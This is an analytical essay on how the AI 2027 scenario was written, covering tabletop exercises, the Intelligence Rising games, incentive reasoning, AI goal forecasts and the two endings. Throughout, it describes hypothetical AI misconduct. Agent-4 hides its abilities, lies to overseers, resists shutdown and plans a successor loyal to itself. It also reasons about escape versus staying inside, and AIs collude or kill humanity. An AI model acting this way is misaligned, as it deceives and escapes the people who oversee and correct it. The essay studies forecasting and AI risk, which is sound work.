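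The AI Futures Project gives three different counts of its tabletop exercises. *AI 2027* cites about 25 as having informed the scenario. The credits on the project's *About Us* page mention "more than a dozen", with hundreds of different people, and later on the page the team says it has developed and run over 30. All three can be true, since 25 is more than a dozen and the largest figure covers every exercise, including any run too late to affect the scenario.

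25 is probably the best figure for the scenario itself. Thirteen games of 14 people would have involved at most 182 players, too few for "hundreds". Twenty-five games of the usual size would have involved 200 to 350 if nobody played twice. "More than a dozen" may be an old number that nobody updated.

### A game from November 2024

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz played the tabletop exercise at a conference called The Curve, a month before the team wrote the draft that became *AI 2027*. In this version of the game, the takeoff happened in 2026. *AI 92 Behind the Curve* (Mowshowitz, 2024) gives enough detail to reconstruct the main events, though not a turn-by-turn account.

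Two groups played separate games. In one, Mowshowitz played OpenAI as its chief executive, Sam Altman, assuming that Altman would have full control of the company by then. He took the worries of the company's alignment team seriously and gave the team roughly what it insisted on. He did no more because he didn't think Altman would, and he thought even this portrayal was, if anything, generous to Altman.

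At one point his side tried to warn the President about alignment, but the woman playing Donald Trump was distracted by geopolitics and didn't respond. The United States combined its AI projects into one, and a struggle followed over who would run it. Altman lost on a die roll, and Mowshowitz switched to playing Elon Musk. The player representing NATO and America's allies kept pointing out how irrelevant those countries had made themselves, which became a running joke.

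The players gave the AIs more and more control, because anyone who held back would lose to a rival who didn't. The AIs only had to seem helpful and aligned, and didn't need to manipulate anyone. There was a pause at the end, but it was too loose to work, and Mowshowitz presumed that misaligned AIs would have prevented a stricter one.

The game ended well anyway, because the first die roll had given the AIs, played by the researcher Jan Kulveit, something close to "true morality". Mowshowitz thought that misaligned AIs were much more likely in such a situation and that they would have led to a bad ending one way or another. The same decisions by the players could therefore have led to the opposite ending. In AI 2027, by contrast, the AI is misaligned in both branches, and the ending depends on what people decide.

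### Outcomes that recur and outcomes that vary

The AI Futures Project reports that every game has had cyberattacks and that most have ended in superintelligence. In some games, the governments are "asleep at the wheel" and the leading company ends up with the power. The AI follows human intentions in some games but not in others. China presumably invades Taiwan in some, and a few have escalated to a third world war.

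Some of these results come largely from the rules. If AI improves at the scenario's pace unless somebody stops it, most games will reach superintelligence. If dice decide the AI's goals, the share of games with a misaligned AI mainly reflects the odds the organisers chose. The authors can learn more from what people do in the games, such as whether a president pays attention or a general orders an invasion.

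Changing one role can also change the result. One participant described playing in two variants. In the first, the US government was far more competent and more alarmed about AI than the organisers expect. It led an international agreement to pause, and the humans won easily. In the second, China had those qualities instead, and the AIs won easily. China had little to offer the United States, which had more computing power and influence, and even a trading partner like Brazil was afraid to support China's proposal. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more aggressively, though the game started only about nine months before superintelligence. With only one game of each kind, it's hard to separate the effect of the role from the skill of the player.

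The AI players have produced some of the strangest moves:

- In one game, all the AIs were misaligned, and they refused to build more capable successors because they didn't expect to be able to control them.
- In another, the American AI stopped improving AI after the Trump administration took over its company. It wanted people it trusted in charge first, although it was willing to sabotage China's progress in the meantime.
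- In a third, the Western AI was aligned, but nobody else knew. Whenever its side tried to draw out its abilities, it announced that it was holding back, which horrified the other players. Afterwards, the player explained that this was meant to ensure a smooth transition.

In the race ending, by contrast, Agent-4 designs a successor that will serve it. The first game gives a reason to question that step, because an AI that can't solve alignment has the same problem with its successor as people have with it. But the AI might build a successor anyway, as companies do, for fear that a rival's AI will build one first. Both arguments seem reasonable, and a writer working alone could easily have missed the first.

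### What the games contributed to the draft

The authors took ideas from the games while drafting 2027, but they don't seem to have published an example of a plot event that a game added, removed or changed. The AI Futures Project says only that the games informed the scenario and helped the team think about how AGI might go. The game Mowshowitz played had a merged American project, and the slowdown ending also concentrates American computing power in one company. But people in the field were already discussing such mergers, so the idea may not have come from a game.

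The team has documented this kind of change elsewhere. While writing its next scenario, it realised that a pause agreed by the United States and China would need technology for checking compliance. Much of that technology didn't exist, so the team added a crash programme earlier in the story. But AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* credits this change to writing the plan out in detail and doesn't mention a game.

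Games could plausibly produce similar corrections. In the game with the competent China, missile strikes on data centres destroyed much of the world's computing power. Taiwan then became more important, because a month of its chip production equalled a larger share of the computing power that remained. A writer describing the strikes might overlook this effect, but someone playing a government short of chips has a reason to notice it.

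The team has also used the games to judge objections. When a reader suggested several strategies in an online discussion of the scenario, one of the authors replied that they were plausible but that none had come up in the games, and added that the players might have lacked imagination. This caveat matters because a dozen people with half an hour per round will overlook many things that a government or a superintelligence would not.

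### Why role-play might give a consistent story

At the 2021 vignettes workshop, a critic could ask whether the US government would really do nothing at a given point in a draft. In a tabletop exercise, the person playing the government can act at that point. The AI Futures Project argues that because players follow the incentives and goals of their roles, the resulting stories are "roughly in equilibrium", meaning that each actor is already doing what best serves its interests, given what the others do.

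A lone writer has to keep track of everyone's interests at once. A writer who wants the story to include a safety treaty may forget that the countries signing it were racing each other a month earlier and would probably look for ways out. A player who has spent the afternoon representing only China has much less to keep track of and is more likely to think of cheating on the treaty.

But players who try to follow their incentives can still do it badly. If Kokotajlo was right that China could have done better by playing more aggressively, that game wasn't in equilibrium. The game in which the President ignored a warning about the most important technology in the world probably wasn't either. Mowshowitz enjoyed that moment because he found it realistic, and he may have been right, since real presidents get distracted.

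A reader of the team's post objected that the test fails for leaders like Trump, who may act on ego or whim. The reader argued that if Xi Jinping insulted Trump on television, American policy would shift a lot even though the country's incentives had hardly changed. Role-play can handle this better than a theory of rational states, because the person playing the president can take offence. But if that happens, the story is believable because a player didn't follow the country's incentives, which is a different argument from the team's.

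The argument is weakest for the AI player. Adler pointed out that a real superintelligence could probably come up with better plans than any of his. A player can follow the AI's incentives and still miss most of its good moves, and this problem grows as the AI becomes more capable. The facilitator can compensate by ruling that the AI succeeds, but then the facilitator's beliefs determine the result. Mowshowitz found that the game depended heavily on assumptions about the technology, especially about when AI becomes superhumanly persuasive. The participant in the two variants doubted that real AIs would be as persuasive as the ones in the game.

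### Evidence from 43 games of Intelligence Rising

The best evidence on the limits of such games comes from Intelligence Rising, a similar exercise that researchers in Oxford and Cambridge began developing before the AI Futures Project existed. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games played from September 2020 to July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours. The game is mainly used for teaching, though its designers also use it to explore possible futures.

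| | AI Futures Project's exercise | Intelligence Rising |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 8 to 14 | Usually 8 to 12, in teams |
| Main roles | Governments, AI companies, the safety community and the AIs | The US, China and two technology companies |
| Time covered by one turn | A few months | Two years |
| Pace of AI | Follows the scenario | Depends on research effort, within a fixed chart of technologies |
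| Whether the AI is safe | Dice set the AI's goals at the start | Usually a die roll at the end |

In Intelligence Rising, each team chooses up to two policy actions per turn and divides its research effort among projects, some of them secret. The facilitator then resolves all the moves together. The most advanced technology in the game is "radically transformative AI", which would change society about as much as farming or the steam engine did.

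Some results match the AI Futures Project's. The theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events. Because the players in these games chose to steal, this gives slightly independent support to the theft at the start of the AI 2027 exercise. In about a third of the more recent games, China invaded Taiwan to take its chip factories.

Players rarely agreed to slow down or develop AI jointly. When they did, the facilitator secretly asked each party whether it would comply, and usually at least one party with significant research capacity cheated. No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, although facilitators explicitly offered the choice in almost every game and many players knew the dangers well.

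Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in this evidence. The three facilitators whose reflections they analyse designed the game together and are also authors of the study. The facilitators acknowledge that they pushed the stories in particular directions, both explicitly and implicitly. They filled in a form describing the events after only 17 of the 43 games, so they relied on memory for many of the others, helped in some cases by reports they had written for clients.

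Several findings also restate assumptions built into the game. One is that governments react slowly and fall behind the companies, but the designers built the game so that companies race ahead and cause problems unless governments act early. The players could have overcome this and mostly didn't, so the finding is still informative, but the same players might have looked like competent regulators in a game with slower companies.

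The designers also made the technology advance faster than they expected it to in reality, partly to show players that progress might surprise them and partly so that the world's politics would still look familiar by the end. To their chagrin, the exaggerated pace turned out to be closer to what happened than their real expectations were. The designers had chosen that pace themselves, so the games didn't forecast it.

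The AI Futures Project's game has the same limitation. AI 2027 treats a takeoff five times slower as plausible. At that speed, the events of April to December 2027 would take more than three years and span a presidential election. A game that keeps to the faster pace can't show how governments would use the extra time.

### Who plays, and what a few dozen games can show

In 25 of the 43 Intelligence Rising games, most players worked in AI development or governance, or were training to. Groups joined largely by word of mouth, and the five conference games were all at Effective Altruism events, where people already tend to worry about AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues argue that expert players make the stories more realistic. They are probably right about the technical details, but people from the same circles also tend to share blind spots.

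The problem is clearest with China. Most players came from Europe and the United States, none of the in-person games took place in China, and many players were less comfortable playing Chinese leaders than Western ones. Yet one of the study's recurring findings is that China acts fairly rationally and consistently to reduce the risk from AI, and the facilitators say they have become more accepting of China "winning" the race, especially under an agreement that protects Western autonomy. The games may have given the facilitators good reasons to value such an agreement, but the results are poor evidence of how Beijing would behave, since they mostly reflect how Westerners imagine it.

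The AI Futures Project has recruited more widely in some respects, with players including congressional staffers, journalists and researchers at leading AI companies. But the team thanks both Adler and Mowshowitz for reviewing drafts of the scenario. Mowshowitz had heard that the one game with players from something like a national security background turned out rather hopeful in key ways, and he wanted to see whether that would happen again. If it did, the usual outcomes would reflect who gets invited as much as they reflect AI.

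The choice of roles also matters. Sentient Futures, a group concerned with animal welfare, ran the AI 2027 exercise once unchanged and then adapted it for its own movement. Its *AGI Animals Wargame* had roles for meat companies, makers of alternative proteins, animal advocates and their funders, so players could negotiate over questions that would hardly come up in the original. The designers of Intelligence Rising tried adding other teams in early games and found that those without advanced AI, or the power to regulate it, rarely changed the outcome, though under the rules of those games most of the power came from AI.

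No team in the 43 games of *Intelligence Rising* delayed deployment for safety. If each game had a 7% chance of producing a delay, there would be only about a 4% chance of seeing none in 43 games. This suggests that delays are rare in the game, on the generous assumptions that every game reached a deployment decision and that the games were independent. It does not show that delays would be rare at real companies, whose staff would have years to think and whose leaders could die if they got it wrong. More games would give a more precise rate for the game, but they would not show whether real companies would behave the same way.

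One participant in the AI Futures Project's games, who was suspicious of how much freedom the organisers have in arranging the scenario, liked the idea of testing the method on history. Students would play through a real past crisis several times, and the organisers would compare the results with what happened. If a fair share of the games ended close to the real event, there would be more reason to trust the method about 2027.

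## How AI 2027 decides what companies, governments and AI systems do

*AI 2027* drew ideas from the games, but it still had to specify what the President does in February 2027, and a chart of computing power doesn't help much with that. So it gave each actor a position in the race, some information and a motive, and based the next move on what an actor in that situation would do.

*AI 2027* keeps the number of actors small. The United States has OpenBrain, and China has DeepCent, which stands in for DeepSeek, Tencent, Alibaba and others. The other American companies are three to nine months behind OpenBrain. DeepCent is about six months behind in mid 2026 and two months behind in August 2027. In *Footnotes*, the scenario's collected notes, Kokotajlo and Lifland compare the six-month gap with the real one between OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, a month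 after OpenAI released o1, which was about as good. But OpenAI had presumably had something like R1 for a few months before that, so the true gap was wider than a month.

When the gap between companies is measured in months, a company that is two months ahead can estimate how much of its lead it would lose by pausing, and its rival can estimate how much of the gap a theft would close.

The White House's scarce resource is attention. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, the administration's top priority is always the crisis of the moment, such as a war in the Middle East or an arms build-up around Taiwan. When AI becomes the second priority in February 2027, it is therefore about as high as a lasting problem can get, which makes it easier to believe that a president would leave the details to his advisers.

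AI 2027 also specifies who knows what. In January 2027, only about 250 people know what Agent-2 can do. Of these, 200 work at OpenBrain, ten of them on alignment, and 50 are officials, including 15 from the White House. Several people in the project are spying for China, some because they have family there. Congress and America's allies know much less, so the Chinese government can react to Agent-2 before the British government can.

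After *AI 2027*, the authors turned this way of thinking into a question for testing policy proposals: "Is the world in equilibrium?" The AI Futures Project claims that its tabletop exercises roughly meet this standard. If an actor in a story could serve its own interests better, the writer should change the story or explain why the actor doesn't do so. The notes to *AI 2027* already contain this kind of check. One note explains that Congress and the courts don't stop OpenBrain because they are too slow, too divided or deferential to the President, and too poorly informed.

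### China chooses when to steal

In AI 2027, Chinese intelligence thinks in mid 2026 that it can steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain will notice and tighten its security. China's leaders can steal Agent-1 now or wait for a better model, by which time OpenBrain may have become too secure to steal from. They have good information because their spies have been inside the company for years.

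A rough calculation shows why waiting is attractive. Suppose China wants as much extra research progress as possible by the end of 2027, and gets the same speedup from a stolen model as OpenBrain does. Agent-1 makes research 1.5 times as fast, so stealing it at the start of July 2026 would add half a month of progress every month, or nine months in total. Agent-2 makes research three times as fast. Stealing it at the end of February 2027 would add two months of progress every month, or 20 months by the end of the year. If a theft in 2026 is certain to work, waiting pays as long as the later theft has at least a 45% chance. (This ignores any improvements China makes to either model.)

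That chance depends on OpenBrain's defences. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) explains the security levels that the team expected at the leading American and Chinese projects. In the story, OpenBrain can hold off top criminal gangs by mid-2026 but is far from able to stop a determined government. China's odds of success should therefore stay well above 45% for some time, so waiting looks like the right choice.

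AI 2027 raises this question in mid 2026 but never shows the Chinese leaders working out the answer. In February 2027 they recognise how important Agent-2 is and order the theft. Russia also tries to steal the model but fails, partly because it waited too long and partly because it hadn't put spies in the right places.

China's failure to try again is harder to explain. After the theft, OpenBrain closes many of its fast connections to the outside, so copying the next model the same way would take more than three months. But Kokotajlo and Lifland concede that China could mount a more invasive operation with $1 billion and 1,000 experts. To rule this out, they rely on American intelligence agencies, which are confident they would see it coming. By August, AI makes China's research 10 times as fast and OpenBrain's 25 times as fast. China's doves suggest physically getting into a data centre,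 while its hawks want action against Taiwan. Neither happens before the story splits. A government that expected to lose a race this important would probably find the billion dollars, and the Americans might not be able to stop the operation even if they knew about it in advance.

### The President leaves OpenBrain in private hands

OpenBrain has to tell the President about Agent-2 before he can decide anything. It tells him because the executive branch is basically the only actor that can still stop the company, and might find out anyway. Lifland told Filan that the authors assumed companies wouldn't want the government to catch them hiding very capable systems. Kokotajlo and Lifland also write in their notes that the White House can help OpenBrain by cutting red tape, assisting with security, overriding state laws and perhaps even slowing down its competitors.

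The officials at the briefing care most about hacking. Agent-2 is only a little worse than the best human hackers, and thousands of copies can work at once. Somebody mentions nationalising OpenBrain, and a staffer writes a memo with options that run from business as usual to a full takeover. Other cabinet officials think a takeover would be premature. The technology industry leaders who advise the President warn that it would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". He follows their advice and only adds security requirements to OpenBrain's contract with the Department of Defense.

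China has already made the opposite choice. In mid 2026, its leader starts to nationalise AI research, and the best researchers gradually move into a group led by DeepCent. The two countries differ largely because China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power, too little to divide among competing companies, whereas the United States is ahead with its companies left as they are.

This makes the President's decision reasonable, but the decision depends heavily on who advises him. His advisers may be right that a takeover would destroy what makes the company valuable, though they also have an interest in saying so. A president with the same information and more generals among his advisers might well have taken the company over. The AI Futures Project later acknowledged the difficulty, using nationalisation as its example. It would be awkward to write that the United States nationalises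 AGI "with 38% probability", so the writer picks one outcome and the reader can't see how likely the other one was.

A reader on the AI Futures Project blog raised the related problem that every scenario assumes certain people have the authority to decide and others will comply. In *AI 2027*, much of the government's authority comes from the defence contract, which starts in 2026. The President adds security requirements to it in February 2027. By May, it requires security clearances for everyone who works on OpenBrain's models, and in October the White House expands it to create the joint committee that oversees the company. This is a believable way for a government to gain control of a company without a new law. *AI 2027* says it is "not at all confident" that a collaboration would take this form, and that it chose one to be concrete.

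Because OpenBrain has kept the White House happy, its American rivals fail in July when they ask for immediate regulation to slow it down. In August, the government draws up a plan to take the rivals' data centres and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%. Kokotajlo and Lifland admit that this would be extremely difficult, legally and politically, if the rivals' chief executives resisted, but suggest that the government could win them over by including them.

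### OpenBrain keeps using a model it suspects

In September 2027, the safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and proposes having Agent-3 design a more transparent successor, even if the successor is less capable. The leaders can accept this proposal or continue with Agent-4. In October, the chief executive proposes a compromise of more safety training and closer monitoring, which would let work continue at almost full speed.

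Continuing to use Agent-4 has large and immediate benefits. It makes algorithmic progress about 50 times as fast, and OpenBrain also relies on it for much of its daily work and cybersecurity, so shelving it would disrupt more than research. The danger is uncertain, and a handful of researchers understand it best. Above all, DeepCent is two months behind, and the leaders fear that a pause would give China the lead.

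They probably exaggerate how quickly DeepCent would catch up. In August, DeepCent's research multiplier is 10. OpenBrain reached that level in June and took three months to get from there to its September level. DeepCent has half as much computing power, has lost its last spy and faces tighter export controls, and AI 2027 says the gap is more likely to grow than to shrink. DeepCent would probably need more than two months to catch up, perhaps three or four, even if OpenBrain stopped completely. Under the safety team's proposal, Agent-3 would keep working.

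Nobody in the story makes this argument. The leaders may be too frightened of China to think of it, or they may not want to after two years of racing. Either explanation would be believable, but by the team's own later standard, the story should make clear which is true.

The AI Futures Project has used the same decision to test a hypothetical law, passed by Congress in 2026, that makes AI companies strictly liable for harm. The law might have prevented some risky public releases, but OpenBrain is using Agent-4 internally, and its leaders are weighing the risk of losing control of an AI against the risk of losing to China. A possible lawsuit would hardly affect their choice. The project concedes that liability could still help in a future where misuse is the main danger.

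### Where the AI systems get their motives

The authors could draw on what past presidents have done to decide how a president would act, but for Agent-4 they first had to decide what it wants. Lifland told Filan that they didn't know, so they wrote a list of possibilities, which became the AI goals supplement, and put what seemed most likely into the story. They also tried a few times at a whiteboard to work out what the AI would want at each point, and why.

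*AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) describes six kinds of goal that training might produce, with arguments for and against each. Three authors gave the probability that each kind would feature prominently in the behavior of an AI like Agent-3. The probabilities can add up to more than 100% because an AI can have several goals at once.

| Kind of goal | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
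| What the company's written rules say | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| What the developers meant | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| A distorted version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Getting rewarded in training | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Things that went along with reward in training | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Something else | 50% | 90% | 50% |

An experiment with a small neural network illustrates the fifth kind of goal. Researchers trained the network to find cheese that was always near the top right corner of a maze. When they put the cheese somewhere else, the network went past it to the corner. During training, going to the corner had worked as well as looking for cheese, and the network had learned the wrong goal. This kind also includes goals like knowledge, power and resources, which help with almost any task and which an AI might come to pursue for their own sake.

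Kokotajlo counters that following the written rules would also have earned a high reward, so it isn't clear why an AI would pick up some other goal instead. The three authors weighed these arguments differently, and Kokotajlo thought it ten times as likely as Larsen did that reward itself would be a prominent goal.

In the story, Agent-3 ends up with a heavily distorted version of OpenBrain's rules, and Agent-4 with goals of the fifth kind. Agent-4 wants to keep doing AI research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid being shut down. AI 2027 compares it to a chief executive who wants profits and obeys regulations only because he has to. Lifland recalled giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to this specific version, in which the AI comes to value such useful things for their own sake. That is much lower than the numbers in the table, but the claim is narrower. The table also covers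 only Agent-3, although the plot depends much more on Agent-4.

The supplement didn't determine whether the AI would be misaligned at all, so this central part of the story rests on the team's judgement. When Filan asked about it, Lifland said misalignment was probably just the team's median view from the start, and that such views are hard to change. The team had no model of alignment comparable to its models of timelines and takeoff. Lifland would like to build one, but thinks it wouldn't be much use without a good way to estimate which goals a given kind of training produces.

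AI 2027 also treats hundreds of thousands of copies of Agent-4 as a single actor. Kokotajlo and Lifland justify this by arguing that the copies are much more alike than the members of any human organisation. In the scenario, a single copy doesn't mind being shut down, because this is routine in research, but the group as a whole tries to preserve itself, as companies and bureaucracies do.

### Choosing moves for a smarter player

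Once Agent-4 has motives, AI 2027 can decide what it does by asking what serves it best, as it does for China. Agent-4 stays inside the company, unlike the dangerous AI in many older stories, which escapes. Lifland explained to Filan that an escaped AI would find few chips it could use unnoticed, since the leading companies control most of them, and would soon fall behind the AI systems still inside those companies. An AI that stays has the company's chips, and before long the company and the government ask it for advice. The best argument for escape is that Agent-4 might not be able to give its successor the goals it wants, in which case it would gain little by staying.

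This is good reasoning about incentives, but people did it, and by this point Agent-4 is better than they are at most things. Predicting its plan is therefore like predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player. The authors know what winning means for Agent-4 from its list of goals, much as a chess player knows that the opponent wants checkmate, but they can't work out the moves from that. A plan that the authors think up can still be useful, because if it would work, a smarter AI has at least one way to win and probably has better ones. Critics who find a flaw in the plan have shown only that this plan fails.

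Later in the scenario, the American and Chinese AI systems agree to build a joint successor that combines their goals. *AI 2027 Response*, a critique of the scenario, accepts that both might gain from such a deal but doubts that they could enforce it, since a few months' difference in development could make one AI far more capable than the other. This criticism is fair, because two actors can both want an agreement and still have no way to make each other keep it.

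### Leaders who act on pride or whim

The reader who imagined Xi Jinping insulting Donald Trump on television pointed out that real leaders don't always follow their incentives. In a reply on the AI Futures Project blog, someone who appears to be one of the authors agreed that the world isn't really in equilibrium, but defended the question as a sanity check for plans. If a plan works only when some major actor behaves very differently from what its interests suggest, that counts against the plan but doesn't rule it out, because the planner can argue that the president, for example, will probably behave irrationally in the required way. The original post also allows for ignorance and failures to coordinate, as long as the writer states the reasons for them.

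*AI 2027* uses leaders' personalities to explain some of their behaviour. China would have done better to centralise its AI research earlier, but it delayed because its leader distrusts software companies and has long dreamed of an economy built on manufacturing. The American President is used to people flattering him and then betraying him, so in August 2027 he worries that the AI systems may be doing the same.

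The reply works better for a plan than for a forecast. Although a plan shouldn't depend on a leader's whims, a forecaster should expect some, even without knowing which ones. In *AI 2027*, the leaders' quirks either delay a sensible decision or prompt a sensible question, and no leader starts a crisis over an insult. Choosing the most likely step each month makes the story too orderly in this way too.

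### The race turned out closer

By August 2026, the assumption of a single leader in each country looked doubtful. Lifland told Filan that when the team began writing in early 2024, OpenAI seemed to be ahead, and it was natural to guess that one company would stay ahead. The race seemed closer by the time they published, but changing the assumption would have affected the whole scenario. The team now thinks a close race is more likely. Lifland added that they could probably have foreseen this, because OpenAI's lead came mostly from using far more computing power before others did, and computing power was not going to stay that concentrated.

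A close race would change the decisions in the story. Lifland expects companies would keep a smaller gap between their internal and released models, so fewer secrets would depend on 250 people. China could steal from whichever company had the worst security. The President would have to choose which company to favour, and Lifland thinks the favourite could probably crush its competitors even if their AI was nearly as good.

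OpenBrain's choice about Agent-4 would change the most if another American company were just as advanced. Shelving Agent-4 would no longer give China the lead, so the main argument for continuing would be much weaker. But OpenBrain's leaders would be afraid of losing to the other company, and Lifland thinks distrust between companies could make the race worse.

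## How the two endings of AI 2027 were chosen

*AI 2027* splits into two endings in October 2027, when the new Oversight Committee votes on whether to keep using Agent-4 inside the company. The committee votes 6–4 to continue in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the slowdown ending.

Everything before the vote is the same in both versions. The slowdown ending attributes the result to public pressure and the members' own fears of misalignment, but in the race ending the members face the same pressure and hear the same briefing, and two of the ten vote the other way. A real committee could easily split like this. But the summary of AI 2027 points out that the people deciding would lose a lot of power by slowing down, which is a reason to expect them to continue.

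### The race ending came first

The team wrote the race ending by choosing whatever seemed most plausible at each step. Then it went back to the vote and looked for the most likely way for humans to stay in control, while keeping the misaligned AI and the concentration of power in the story. This took several attempts. AI 2027 explains in a note that the second ending was harder to write because it had to reach a good outcome from a bad situation.

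The race ending is a forecast of what will probably happen next, while the slowdown ending is a forecast of the most likely way humans would keep control, assuming they do. It is possible to make the second forecast sensibly even if humans are very unlikely to keep control, just as a doctor can describe how a patient would most likely survive a disease that kills nearly everyone who catches it.

The team chose the outcome of the slowdown ending before writing it, which is roughly the approach Kokotajlo had criticised in 2021. It had little choice, because it didn't think a hopeful ending was the most plausible one, and it was open about working this way. But this approach makes it tempting to have the AI behave carelessly, and the scenario shows signs of this right after the vote.

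The committee first locks the memory bank that Agent-4's copies share, so half a million of them have to message each other in English on Slack. The researchers then take frozen versions of Agent-4 from different weeks and question each one separately about its past work. The versions can't coordinate their stories, so their lies contradict each other. The researchers work out that Agent-4 has mostly learned how to read the inner workings of AI systems and has been hiding this so that it could make the next model loyal to itself. This convinces the committee to shut Agent-4 down.

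One reader objected online, roughly, that such a capable AI would not let the committee get that far. One of the authors replied that Agent-4 might be much better at AI research than at office politics, and that the committee might have made its decision out of Agent-4's sight. The author added that anyone who still finds this implausible could treat it as an objection to the slowdown ending, because the race ending already shows an AI getting its way through politics. The reply is reasonable, but it means that a reader who rates Agent-4's political skills more highly should think the slowdown ending less likely.

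### What follows from the vote and what needs luck

The table follows both endings to 2030. The last column is an interpretation and doesn't come from the authors.

| Date | Race ending | Slowdown ending | Source of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2027 | Quick fixes make the warning signs go away | Researchers catch Agent-4 lying, and OpenBrain shuts it down | The vote, and luck that Agent-4 gives itself away |
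| November 2027 | Agent-4 builds Agent-5 to serve it; the President rejects a pause treaty with China | OpenBrain builds Safer-1, which reasons in readable English; the President gives it most of its rivals' computing power | The vote, and luck that the rivals cooperate |
| December 2027 | Agent-5 reaches superintelligence and advises top officials | OpenBrain has lost its lead; the US and China consider a deal but do nothing | The vote |
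| January to April 2028 | Agent-5 gains more and more autonomy | Safer-2 is aligned in January; Safer-4 reaches superintelligence in April | Luck that the new training method works, and keeps working |
| The treaty | In 2029, the American and Chinese AIs replace themselves with Consensus-1, which serves them both | In July 2028, the two AIs agree on a Consensus-1 that enforces a deal favouring the US | Luck that the two countries don't go to war first |
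| November 2028 | The story skips the election | The Vice President wins a mostly fair election | Luck that the committee gives both parties equal help from AI |
| 2030 | Consensus-1 kills almost everyone | China's government falls, and people settle the solar system | Luck that the committee uses its power fairly well |

The vote gives OpenBrain more researchers and a model whose thoughts they can read, but that model, Safer-1, is still misaligned because its training is largely the same as Agent-4's. OpenBrain used Agent-4 to help train it, since people could no longer keep up with the research on their own. The plot depends on Agent-4 having failed to sabotage its replacement, or not having tried.

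The researchers make progress by training many misaligned models, reading their thoughts to see what went wrong, and changing the training. This produces Safer-2, which is aligned and readable. Safer-3 goes back to a more advanced design that people can't read, so Safer-2 has to help check it. By April, AI systems have written most of the tests and safety arguments for Safer-4, and the human researchers disagree about whether it is aligned. Some beg for more time. OpenBrain carries on because China is close behind, which was also the argument for racing in October, but this time the AI turns out to be aligned.

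The most likely good ending can still be unlikely. Six rows of the table include some luck. If each piece of luck had a 70% chance given the ones before it, all six would happen about 12% of the time. If the committee also had only a 40% chance of voting to slow down, the whole path would have about a 5% chance. These numbers are invented, and people might keep control in other ways, so this isn't an estimate of humanity's chances.

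The slowdown ending also delays superintelligence by only four months compared with the race ending. In February 2028 of the slowdown ending, OpenBrain expects to make a million robots a month by the middle of the year, a rate the race ending reaches at the end of the year. The two endings even share a nearly identical passage about the economy of 2028, with only the AI's name changed. In both, AI systems in government manage job losses "so adroitly that people are happy to be replaced". An ordinary citizen that year would have no easy way of telling which ending they were living in.

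### Why the authors don't recommend the slowdown

AI 2027 says in two boxes that its slowdown ending is not a recommendation. Its authors think the committee is right to slow down, but they don't endorse many of the choices that follow, and they consider the ending's assumptions about alignment optimistic. They describe the ending as their best guess at how people could "muddle through" with luck, rude awakenings, hard technical work and good people winning power struggles. In a note to the scenario, they reject presenting a hoped-for future as a prediction to help bring it about.

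The slowdown ending looks happy mostly because the other one ends in extinction, and it includes much that a reader might not want. After the mergers, a committee of 10 to 20 executives and officials controls the AI systems. The summary of AI 2027 labels the last stage "OpenBrain Committee Takeover" and says that the committee "thankfully" uses its power in a way that is largely good for the world. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander wrote that one could fairly call rule by such a group "technofeudalism". In February 2028, Safer-3 offers the President a choice between doing nothing, racing to crush China and making a deal. He chooses to crush China, knowing that this could lead to nuclear war. Later, China's own AI betrays its government.

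The authors think that many people, including those running Anthropic and OpenAI, seem to be aiming for something like the slowdown ending. They also think most of the companies might be aiming for the race ending without the misalignment, since most of the staff they had talked to didn't expect to need to slow down. They asked the companies to write ten-page scenarios of their own. This was a good request, because a company describing each month would have to say when it would check its AI and who would control it.

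*AI 2027* said that the team would later publish its own recommendations, which would be quite different. These came out 15 months later, in July 2026. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the team proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, making AI companies more transparent, and spreading power across more companies and countries. In the slowdown ending, by contrast, superintelligence arrives in 2028 and one company gets most of America's computing power. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander called the new scenario a "wish list", and Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, report that it isn't a prediction. Separating the forecast from the advice makes each easier to understand, but for over a year the slowdown ending was the closest thing to a plan that most readers of *AI 2027* had seen.

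### What readers infer from two endings

Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, summarized the scenario as predicting either utopia, at least from an American perspective, or total annihilation by 2030, without giving odds for either. A reviewer at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, writing in a personal capacity in the institute's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), said the scenario predicts "a strong chance" that everyone will be effectively dead in six years. Both readings are possible because *AI 2027* doesn't give a probability for either ending.

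In his announcement, Alexander wrote that AI could move against humans as early as 2030 if it is misaligned, and that power will by default concentrate in a small group if it is aligned, but he also didn't say how likely he thought each case was. The best clue is that the race ending seemed most plausible to the authors when they wrote it, which ranks the endings but doesn't give their probabilities. Both endings depend on Agent-4's particular goals, which Lifland gave a 10% or 20% chance, so by his estimate the two stories together had at most about a one in five chance of being right in detail.

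A reader could easily guess that the endings are equally likely, because there are two of them and the committee votes 6–4 to continue in one and 6–4 to slow down in the other. Racing would have seemed more likely if the committee had voted 8–2 to continue, and four of those eight members had changed their minds in the slowdown ending. The slowdown ending also has 15 chapters after October, while the race ending has five, and extra detail tends to make a story more convincing.

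The pairing also combines two separate questions, whether people slow down and whether the AI ends up aligned. *AI 2027* shows a race that ends badly and a slowdown that ends well. It doesn't show a committee that slows down and still fails, for example because Safer-4 was fooling everyone, or a race that turns out well because the AI was aligned from the start, which many people at AI companies expect. Leaving out the successful race makes sense, since Agent-4 is already misaligned by October. But the failed slowdown starts from the same premises as the published endings, and without it a reader may conclude that slowing down is enough.

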